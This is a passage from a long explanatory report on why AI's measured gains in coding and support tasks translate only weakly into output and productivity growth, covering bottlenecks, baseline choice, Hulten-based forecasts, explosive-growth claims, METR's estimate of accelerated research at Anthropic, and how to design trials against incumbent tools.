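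Teams may have begun to take on bigger issues, in which case a flat count of issues would hide real growth. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the issues had grown. The model might still miss improvements in quality, such as a feature that works better but would have taken just as long to build.

Code review seems to have kept faster coding from producing an equal gain in output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The firms did not appear to be using the faster coding to cut jobs either. The estimates for agents rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but they are too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs.

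### From code to releases

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed individual developers through to the release of new software. It combined public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had the tools.

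The table shows how much developers' activity changed once they had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

| Activity | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt AI just as they begin a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI and compared their autocomplete results with those of the earlier field experiments at Microsoft and Accenture. Timing may also explain some of the gap between code and releases. Quartz (2026) notes that code may ship weeks or months after someone writes it, and that agents able to work alone became widely available only in mid-2025.

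Demirer and colleagues summarise the losses with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the code AI helps to produce and the human work that follows, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In a simplified version with two equally important inputs, output is

Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the human work on later steps. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%, because nobody has more time to check and release it. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

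The same elasticity would sharply reduce estimates of how much AI has accelerated research. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as they did a few years ago. In a model that gives coding a weight of one-third, that increase doubles research output if the elasticity is 1, but raises it by only 14% if the elasticity is 0.25. Anthropic's actual gain could be much higher than 14%, because researchers can spend the time they save on other steps, which AI may also speed up.

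### Four explanations

Several things could keep AI's gains on tasks from appearing in output, and more than one may apply. The tools AI replaces may already have been good. Other steps may slow the work, firms may not have reorganised yet, or the statistics may miss some of what AI produces.

#### Good incumbents

If AI adds little to existing tools, it should have a large advantage over unaided people and a small one over current practice. Firms with the weakest software should gain the most from AI. This explains part of the gap between benchmarks and workplace results. Alibaba's support agents, for example, already had a library of approved replies, and access to AI shortened their chats by only 1.1%.

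But several gains over ordinary tools are too large for this to be the whole explanation. Customer-support agents at an American software company resolved 15% more issues an hour with AI than with their usual software. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study already had programming tools when they adopted agents, and their pull requests still rose by 23%. The number of issues they finished barely changed. Both results come from a comparison with the same kind of firm without agents, so a badly chosen baseline can't explain the difference between them.

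The pattern across industries doesn't fit this explanation well either. In the first version of the executive survey, British firms in information and communications reported the largest gain, 0.8% over three years, although they presumably had better software than most. But they also do more of the writing and programming that AI is good at, which might outweigh the effect of better software.

Weak effects on the whole economy do not by themselves show that the incumbent explanation is right. One firm might use AI for all its work and save 2% compared with its old software, while another uses AI for 5% of its work and saves 40% on that part. Both save 2% overall, so their accounts would look the same. But the first has little more to gain from this AI, while the second could gain a great deal by using it more widely. National productivity figures combine millions of such firms, so they can't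 be used to tell the two cases apart.

#### Bottlenecks

If a slow step is holding up the rest, gains should shrink after that step and unfinished work should pile up before it. Chen and Stratton's data on code review fit this pattern well. They are stronger evidence of a slow step than the shrinking gains in the GitHub study, because gains could also shrink if the extra code was not worth much.

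That is a particular risk with lines of code, which rose in METR's first trial even though the developers worked more slowly. The gap between 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases is more informative, although developers can also split the same work into more pull requests.

Even the software that reached the public does not seem to have found many users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and barely at all in one of the others. But total use of new apps during their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which, but faster code review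 would not solve either problem.

A bottleneck in review may not be permanent. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article about the GitHub study, the researchers say AI will be able to address the bottlenecks as it improves. If the software team in the example also made review twice as fast, each feature would take 65 hours instead of 80, and the team would release 54% more features than before AI. Writing would then take 20 hours, review 15, and testing and release 30, so the next improvement would have to come from testing.

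This also complicates the choice of baseline. An AI tool that speeds up review saves the team 15 hours per feature whether or not the team already uses AI to write code. But those 15 hours raise output by about 18% if the team doesn't, because each feature then takes 100 hours, and by about 23% if it does, because each feature then takes 80. The baseline matters much more when reviewers are a separate group, because a tool for writing code may be worth nothing until the firm also has a tool for reviewing it.

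#### Slow reorganisation

A firm can also have the right tool and hardly use it. In late 2025, American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI about 1.8 hours a week on average. If AI makes them 25% faster during that time, they save 27 minutes a week, or 1.1% of a 40-hour week. If half of that saving becomes extra output for the firm, and the gain builds up over three years, AI adds just under 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

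This is very close to the executives' revised estimate. The match is partly luck, since the 25% and the half are assumptions, but it shows that such light use would produce about this small a national effect even if the tools work well. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a nationally representative survey, describes use in the United States as "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations, but for most tasks fewer than half of the workers who do them use it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) likewise describes a minimal effect on the whole economy as expected while adoption is low, and argues that larger gains will take time and further investment.

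If AI follows the J-curve, firms that reorganise should first become less productive and later overtake others. Furman sees signs of this and divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not really used AI on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and become much more productive.

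The survey evidence for a dip in productivity is weak. Among the minority of executives who reported any effect, positive answers outweighed negative ones in all four countries. Some executives may not have counted people hired to explore AI as an effect of AI, but if reorganising had greatly reduced productivity at many firms, more executives would probably have noticed.

The uncounted work would also have to be very large to hide a boom. Orrell reports that some of the American firms in the revised survey expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. If every private employer in the country also devoted staff time worth $2,000 per employee to reorganising, the statistics would miss about $270 billion of investment across about 135 million employees, or slightly less than 1% of GDP. If that investment had grown from nothing over three years, leaving it out would have reduced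 measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. That matters, because it is more than executives think AI has added, but including it would not turn today's modest growth into a boom.

Electricity is an encouraging comparison partly because we know that it eventually raised productivity. Many other technologies had disappointing early results and never improved, but people don't cite those as J-curves. AI may spread faster than electric motors did, since a firm can subscribe to a new model in an afternoon without building a new factory. Changing who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes could take much longer.

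#### Output the statistics miss

GDP mostly counts what people pay for. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying subscribers to its standard service out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. The benefit to free users hardly appears in household consumption figures. Adding it would help, but not dramatically, since even the willingness-to-accept estimates imply that American consumers' benefit grew by less than 0.2% of GDP between July 2025 and March 2026.

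Statisticians can also record a gain from AI as a fall in investment. They often value software that a firm writes for its own use at what it cost to make. Suppose a firm used to spend $1 million on such a program and now spends $300,000 because AI writes most of it. Unless statisticians also recorded a fall in the price of making software, they would record $700,000 less investment, even though the firm has the same program. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same problem for text, images and films that firms make with AI at almost no cost.

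Prices are another difficulty because AI improves so quickly. The newsletter Import AI summarises a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, who put the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that this output, adjusted for quality, was growing by about 2,600% a year. Spending on computing for AI rose 2.4 times, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, while quality-adjusted output rose about 24 times. The price of a given level of AI ability must therefore have fallen by about 90%.

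That figure doesn't mean that GDP is missing an enormous benefit, because 24 times as much output is not worth 24 times as much to users. Computers became a trillion times faster than hand calculation without making anyone a trillion times richer. Much of the output also goes to other firms, and GDP already includes what those firms sell. Suppose a law firm buys $1,000 of AI services and uses them to produce contracts that it sells to consumers for $10,000. GDP counts the $10,000 once, with $1,000 credited to the AI company and $9,000 to the law firm. If statisticians decide that the AI company produced more, they must also record that the law firm used more, so the total stays the same.

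Incorrect AI prices mainly affect which industry is credited with the output. They can distort total output when AI goes directly to consumers or foreign buyers, or counts as investment. One reader of the newsletter raised a related objection, asking what value AI adds that is not already counted in consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. Free chatbots are a reasonable example of such value, unlike AI that a firm uses to make things it sells.

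Errors in measuring GDP also cannot explain the results from software firms, because those studies don't use GDP. Chen and Stratton counted finished issues, and Demirer and colleagues counted releases, neither of which depends on a price. The figures for new apps include free ones, so if AI had led to much more useful free software that GDP leaves out, use of new apps should have risen. The largest gap in this evidence is software that companies write for their own staff, which never appears in an app store and is not covered by the GitHub study.

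## How does the choice of baseline change growth forecasts?

Economists using the same formula have made very different forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity over the next ten years. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first released in 2024) forecasts that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) forecasts 0.68 points. The formula includes the saving from using AI, so forecasters must choose a baseline to compare AI with. A bad choice can triple the result, but it is not the main reason these two forecasts differ.

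### From a cheaper task to a richer country

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country spends 5% of its output on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The same books now take 4% of output, and the people and equipment behind the other 1% can make something else. TFP therefore rises by about 1%:

TFP gain ≈ share of output spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

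Hulten showed that economists don't need to trace how bookkeeping affects bakeries and banks, because the amount firms spend on it already reflects how much they need it. This holds for small changes in competitive markets, where the people and equipment freed up are worth as much in their new work as in their old work.

The share in the formula comes from what firms spend now, with the software they already have, so the saving must be measured against that same spending. A test against unaided people measures the saving for an economy without that software, so its result does not match a share taken from today's accounts.

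### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Both papers split the share and the saving into two parts each. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
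| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

In Acemoglu's column, the first two inputs mean that AI will affect about 4.6% of output, and the next two mean that it will cut the cost of that work by 14.4%. Multiplying these percentages gives 0.66% over the decade.

The baseline enters Acemoglu's forecast through the 27% figure, which averages the results of two experiments. One found a 40% gain among professionals who wrote short business documents with ChatGPT, and the other was the customer-support trial, which first reported a 14% gain. In the writing experiment, the control group worked on their own computers without ChatGPT. In the support trial, agents without AI kept their usual documents and coaching. Both figures are therefore gains over people with ordinary software, so the forecast already uses existing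 tools as its baseline. Lowering it further because AI should be compared with existing tools would make the same correction twice.

The 27% average mixes two units. The writers took 40% less time, while the support agents resolved 14% more issues an hour, which is the same as taking 12% less time per issue. Using 12% would lower the average only to 26%, but mixing units has a much larger effect when the gains are large.

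A better reason to doubt the 27% is that both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. The 23% is also old. It comes from a study that found AI would pay for itself in 23% of the computer vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure for a ten-year forecast assumes AI will not get cheaper, and that vision may be a poor guide to generative AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but uses newer studies of the tasks and the savings.

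Acemoglu also argues for a lower number. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his argument, most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and complex work that depends on context will be harder.

The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues offers a rough check. In its revised version, executives credit AI with 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year so far. Three years at that rate would nearly equal the gain Acemoglu forecasts for the whole decade. The executives expect 0.6 points a year next, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's figure. But these are their own estimates of output per worker, which can rise even if TFP doesn't.

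### Where the tenfold difference comes from

Aghion and Bunel used a higher saving partly because they added a third experiment, in which programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also put the support agents' gain at 25%, the level it reached after a few months. The three results average about 40%.

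This accounts for little of the gap between the two forecasts. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 27%, their forecast would still be 0.46 points a year, seven times his. If Acemoglu had used their 40%, his ten-year gain would rise only from 0.66% to about 1%. Even if AI did the affected work with no labour, his other assumptions would limit the gain to 2.4%.

Most of the difference comes from estimates of how much work AI will affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of which tasks AI could speed up substantially. Aghion and Bunel based their 60% on a study of the abilities that jobs require. This method counts much more work as affected, because most office jobs need abilities that AI has, such as reading and writing. The published estimates they considered ranged from 18.5% to 68%.

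Their figure for the share of tasks where AI would pay for itself depends on the price of AI. If computing gets 22% cheaper a year, they expect the vision study's 23% to reach about 50% within ten years. If it gets 50% cheaper a year, the share reaches about 80%, which would lift their forecast to 1.1 points a year. The price of AI of a given ability has recently fallen even faster, by about 90% in a year according to the estimate in Import AI. But firms also pay staff to connect AI to their files and check its work, and those costs fall much more slowly.

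Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year when they take the lowest and highest value of every input. A forecast that varies almost twentyfold is of limited use for planning, though it shows which inputs need better data.

They also estimated AI's effect without the formula, by comparing it with earlier technologies. As electricity spread in Europe, growth in output per hour rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–1932. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread. If AI does as much, growth will be 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points higher for a time. The baseline here is the economy just before each technology spread, so the gain includes reorganised factories and new products that a task-by-task comparison would miss. But the method attributes everything that changed between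 two periods to one technology, and it relies on two technologies already known to have succeeded.

### The same forecast with different baselines

The invoice firm's costs show how much the wrong baseline could distort a growth forecast. Suppose all the work in Acemoglu's 4.6% of output were like reading invoices, which costs $5 per invoice by hand, $1.20 with template software and $0.90 with AI. These are total costs, so the calculation doesn't need labour's share.

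| What firms use now | What the forecaster compares AI with | Saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Templates | 25% | 1.2% |
| 27% by hand, the rest templates | Each firm's present method | 60% | 2.7% |
| Templates | Hand work | 82% | 3.8% |

The bottom row is wrong. Firms that spend $1.20 per invoice can save 82% only if AI reads each invoice for 22 cents, but AI costs 90 cents per invoice.

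The middle row is correct as a forecast of how much these firms will save, but how much of that saving is due to AI depends on a guess about what they would have done without it. Suppose all the firms still working by hand would have bought template software during the decade. That alone would have raised TFP by 2.1%, so AI adds only 0.6%. If none of them would have bought it, AI adds the full 2.7%.

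### A trend that already includes software

The same problem exists for the whole economy, because earlier software helped produce the growth that forecasters treat as normal. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that generative AI may be no more important than the earlier information technology already reflected in the trend. They note that productivity has grown only modestly in an era of mature machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones.

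Suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year, and new software has been supplying 0.5 points of that. If AI adds 0.68 points on top, growth rises to about 2.2%. But if the programmers and investors who produced the old improvements all move to AI, the 0.5 points disappear and growth rises only to about 1.7%. AI contributes 0.68 points either way, but growth rises by 0.68 points in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Forecasters who add AI's contribution to the existing trend assume that older kinds of software would keep improving as before.

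Baily and colleagues consider this possible but not the most likely outcome. They distinguish three kinds of invention. The light bulb made work easier after dark, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo was a general-purpose technology, so its effect lasted much longer. The microscope made research more productive. They find substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, which is a reason to expect it to add more to growth than another round of office software would.

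Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects AI's productivity gains to fall short even of those from the computer boom around 2000. Computers and the web sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could usually trust the result. Someone might type a wrong number into a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet did not make arithmetic mistakes. AI writes the document or code, and its errors can look plausible, so an expert has to check the work. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax". In one of his examples, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations invented by AI, which the opposing lawyers caught.

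His argument helps explain why savings differ so much between jobs, but it isn't a reason to deduct more from Acemoglu's 27%. Both experiments behind that figure timed people who were free to check the AI's output, so the result already includes the time they spent checking. But a lawyer is liable for an invented fact, unlike a participant in a writing experiment, so savings from the experiment may not carry over to law, medicine or finance.

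Frey cites METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, as evidence that checking AI's output can cancel the whole gain. METR's later estimates, though biased, suggest that AI saves time. He also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, in which productivity grew by just 0.2% in a year, but one weak year is little evidence about growth over a decade.

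### Savings too large for the formula

Hulten's formula is an approximation that works when costs change only slightly. If AI becomes much cheaper than the methods it replaces, forecasters can enter the same improvement into the formula in several ways and get very different answers.

In the experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), each year of AI progress cut people's task times by 8%. The paper replaces Acemoglu's 27% with a productivity boost of 175% "relative to the human baseline". Multiplying this by a 19.9% share of tasks and a 57% labour share gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's. Part of the increase comes from leaving out his 23% factor, which limits the count to tasks where using AI would be profitable, and this omission alone raises the result more than fourfold.

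The rest comes almost entirely from the 175%. A worker whose productivity rises 175% does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so the same work takes 64% less time. The 175% can't be a cost saving, because a cost can't fall by more than 100%. If the formula uses the 64% saving instead, the gain falls from 20% to about 7%, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% lowers it further to 1.7%.

Five years of 8% reductions would make people only about 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the 2.75-fold speedup must be the advantage that people with AI already had over people without it. That advantage is still to come for a worker who has not started using AI, but it is already part of the current output of one who uses it every day, so counting it again would overstate future growth.

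Even a correctly converted saving can be the wrong number to use, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The table shows the gain, as a share of output, from a task that takes up 5% of a country's spending today. The elasticity is how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, as in the earlier railway calculation.

| Old cost ÷ new cost | Buyers want no more than before (elasticity 0) | Buyers spend the same amount (−1) | Buyers spend more (−2) |
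|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.45% | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 11.5% | 45% |

The three columns hardly differ when the cost falls by about 10%, but they differ by a factor of ten when it falls by 90%. The left-hand column uses the percentage saving, so it can never exceed the 5% that people spend today. The right-hand column uses the percentage rise in output per hour, such as the 175%, which is justified only if demand is very responsive.

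The middle column uses the logarithm of the cost ratio. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three other economists measure savings this way in a set of scenarios that MIT Stone Center compares with the earlier forecasts:

| Scenario to 2030 | Tasks affected | Share of each task done with AI | Output per hour on that work | TFP gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | +35% | 0.7% |
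| Substantial | 30% | 40% | +57% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | +123% | 13.4% |

The extreme scenario adds about 2.1 points a year, three times Aghion and Bunel's forecast. Multiplying its inputs would give 14.4%, so even at this size the short formula comes close to the economists' full model, because both make similar assumptions about how buyers respond. Nobody knows how buyers respond when work becomes ten times cheaper.

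The formula can fail for other reasons too. It undercounts the gain where firms charge well above their costs and produce too little, as Fogel's critics argued about railways. It overcounts the gain if the people AI replaces find only worse-paid work or none. It also gives no weight to anything the country spends nothing on today. A treatment for a disease that doctors cannot yet treat has a share of zero, so the formula would value it at zero no matter how much suffering it prevented or how many working years it saved.

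### AI as workers and researchers

The strongest objection to the low forecasts is that they treat AI as a better tool. A better tool makes a worker faster, but an employer still needs the worker. An AI system that could do a person's whole job would be more like an additional worker who could be manufactured. Comparing it only with last year's software would overlook this addition to the workforce.

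Economists can describe the effect with the textbook model of growth that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. The stock of machines, buildings and software grows each year by

investment as a share of output × output per dollar of capital − the share of capital that wears out

Today's economy produces perhaps 33 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by 0.20 × 33% − 5%, or about 1.7% a year. Firms can't speed this up for long by investing more, because the number of workers is limited. A second excavator for the same driver adds little, so output per dollar of capital falls.

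If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, a new excavator would not need a human driver. Output per dollar of capital would stop falling, and the economy could keep growing at the rate given by the formula. Suppose a $10,000 robot produced $10,000 of output a year. With the same rate of investment, the economy would grow by 20% − 5%, or 15% a year, without further inventions.

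AI that does research could matter even more. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out its most important channels. It argues that even a mild change in research, such as more fields making advances with computing-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their forecast leaves out the production of ideas and may therefore be too low.

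This omission could make a growth forecast much too low. Suppose a country spends 3% of its output on research, and that research produces all of its 1% yearly TFP growth. AI then halves the cost of research. Hulten's formula counts the saving of 1.5% of output once, but leaves out the value of any extra discoveries. If the country keeps spending 3%, it gets twice as much research, and TFP might grow by 2% a year. The country would then be about 10% richer than otherwise after ten years and 34% richer after thirty, and the gap would keep widening.

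The country would gain less if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, or if part of the research process stays slow. Aghion and Bunel give the example of AI that suggests millions of new materials, which people still have to test in experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes work by Jones in which slow steps like this limit how much AI can add. It also describes a newer model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough. The theory doesn't settle how much AI will add, because that depends on how fast automation spreads.

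### Forecasts of 10% growth and more

Some people in the AI industry expect growth far beyond anything in the scenarios above. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several of their forecasts and explain why they disagree. They suggest thinking about how much richer people would be after 15 years, because growth rates can sound deceptively modest. The right-hand column below applies this to each forecast:

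| Yearly growth | Who suggests it | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Roughly the current trend | 1.3 times today's |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas | 1.8–2.1 times |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 4–8 times |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in an essay on AI's next decade | 51 times |
| 100% | Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | 33,000 times |

The last row assumes fifteen doublings in a row, which Douglas may not have meant. He advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year.

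Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, and they agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. But they argue that such growth would require five things within 10 to 15 years: AI automates work quickly across the whole economy; people keep spending heavily on what it automates; someone buys the extra output and firms invest to produce it; AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value; and AI speeds up technological progress by automating research. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable expectation, with enormous uncertainty, and have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

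The table of elasticities shows why the condition about spending matters. If AI makes accounting almost free but people want only slightly more accounting, they spend the savings on other things, such as childcare, restaurant meals or land. Growth then depends on how fast those can expand. In the robot example, machines do everything, so this limit never applies. If people keep spending half their income on things that only people can provide, making the other half free would double what they can afford. After that, they could get richer only as fast as the human half improved.

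American workers' light use of AI so far mostly supports Moll and Imas on the speed of automation. But adoption figures can't show whether AI is speeding up research, because that effect would appear first inside the companies that build AI.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

METR examined this question at Anthropic over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

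The baseline is the company's own earlier pace, when its staff were already using AI. METR was therefore measuring how much faster research has become since late 2025, not the speedup over research without AI. If AI was already helping before then, its total effect is larger than the measured speedup.

The estimate relies on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies gives 1.4. According to METR, the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth, or because other companies tune their models more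 closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR reports that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. The public evidence is enough to show that Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but it gives much weaker support for any explanation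 of why.

The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Some of the difference comes from models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could explain the scores as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

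Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it and the methods researchers discover. If each had been contributing half of the progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double total progress. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If research work and experiments matter equally, as in the common model that multiplies their square roots, researchers must do nine times as much work to make discoveries three times as fast.

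Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates a gain of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because each new method is harder to find than the last. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. It is far above the more than twofold gain that Kwa inferred in July, although Kwa counted only the effect of coding agents.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same calculation gives only about a threefold increase in the work researchers do. Staff estimates are not an independent check, since people in METR's trials have badly overestimated how much AI helped them.

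Anthropic's safety policy uses an earlier baseline than METR's. The company reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when AI makes progress twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

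Faster AI research would affect the task-based forecasts mainly by making better and cheaper models available sooner, which would speed up economic growth only if firms also adopted them sooner. If ten years of expected progress took five, and firms adopted AI as quickly as it improved, Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain would also arrive in five years, adding about 1.4 percentage points a year instead of 0.68. If firms still needed ten years to reorganise, the forecast would not change. Neither case comes close to 10% growth, which would require AI to take over far more than the 30% of output in that forecast, or to speed up research in other industries as much as it may have done at Anthropic.

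## How should an evaluation with an incumbent baseline be designed?

METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy measure how much research has sped up against different baselines because they serve different purposes. A firm testing a new tool also has to choose a baseline, and should do so before collecting any data.

### Start with the decision

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI. One is to choose a single main outcome in advance and match it to the decision the trial will inform. Another is to justify what the control group gets: no tool, a placebo interface (the same program with the AI features switched off), an alternative tool or standard practice. The guidelines leave the choice of control open, but it usually follows from the decision the trial will inform.

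| Decision or question | What to compare the AI with |
|---|---|
| Should a firm buy an AI tool? | The best method it could use instead, including a better set-up of its present software |
| How much will the firm's costs fall? | What the firm does now |
| Should it move to a newer AI model? | The model it uses now |
| Can AI take over a job completely? | The person who does the job, with their usual software |
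| How are AI's abilities changing over the years? | People tested once under recorded conditions |
| Has AI made a kind of attack easier? | The tools attackers had at a fixed date |
| Would releasing one more model add to that danger? | Everything attackers can get today, including other models |

According to the guidelines, a well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives a credible answer to the wrong question. A badly chosen control group causes the same problem.

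### A trial with three arms

Suppose a small insurer's staff take 60 minutes to write a claim report, using software that nobody has ever adjusted. Setting up templates for the common types of claim would cut the time to 48 minutes. Adding an AI assistant without adjusting the software would cut it to 42 minutes.

| Arm | Minutes per report | Saving against current practice | Saving against improved software |
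|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 60 | – | – |
| Improved software | 48 | 20% | – |
| AI assistant | 42 | 30% | 12.5% |

A trial with only the first and last arms would show a 30% saving, and the insurer would probably credit all of it to AI, even though 12 of the 18 minutes saved did not require AI.

The middle arm can also change what the insurer should buy. If the insurer writes 1,000 reports a year and staff time costs $40 an hour, AI saves $12,000 a year and the templates save $8,000. If the AI costs $6,000 a year and the templates cost $1,000 a year to maintain, the net saving is $6,000 with AI and $7,000 with the templates. A two-arm trial would show that AI saves twice what it costs, but not that the templates would save more after costs.

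The insurer could also use AI and the templates together, which calls for a fourth arm. If AI cuts the time with templates from 48 minutes to 38, it saves another $6,667 a year, slightly more than its price, and is worth buying after all. If it cuts the time only to 44 minutes, it saves $2,667 and isn't worth buying. The three-arm trial can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show whether AI and the templates save the same minutes or different ones. An insurer that can't afford four arms could take the times for current practice from its own records, but that comparison would be less reliable than a randomised one.

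### Tuning both tools

The middle arm is only useful if its software is set up properly. Many researchers who tested neural networks on fluid equations compared them with a poorly chosen standard method. A workplace trial can go wrong similarly if the AI supplier's engineers spend a month refining prompts while the older program keeps its default settings. A reasonable rule is to have the people who know each tool best set it up, allow the same number of hours for each tool, and publish that number.

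Equal hours can still favour the older tool, because its users have had years to learn it. Both groups therefore need training and some practice before the timing starts. The guidelines warn against giving extra training only to the AI group, since nobody could then separate the effect of the training from that of the AI.

They also recommend identical interfaces for both groups, apart from the AI. This helps a researcher isolate what the AI contributes, but it can mislead a buyer. If the new product also has a faster search box, the control group's placebo version would have it too. The insurer can't buy the AI without the search box, so its control group should use the software the insurer would otherwise keep.

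### Finished work and its full cost

A time saving has little value if the work is worse. Under the guidelines, researchers set the grading criteria before the trial, and graders apply the same criteria to all the work without knowing which group produced it. The simplest way to combine speed and quality is to keep timing until the work meets the criteria.

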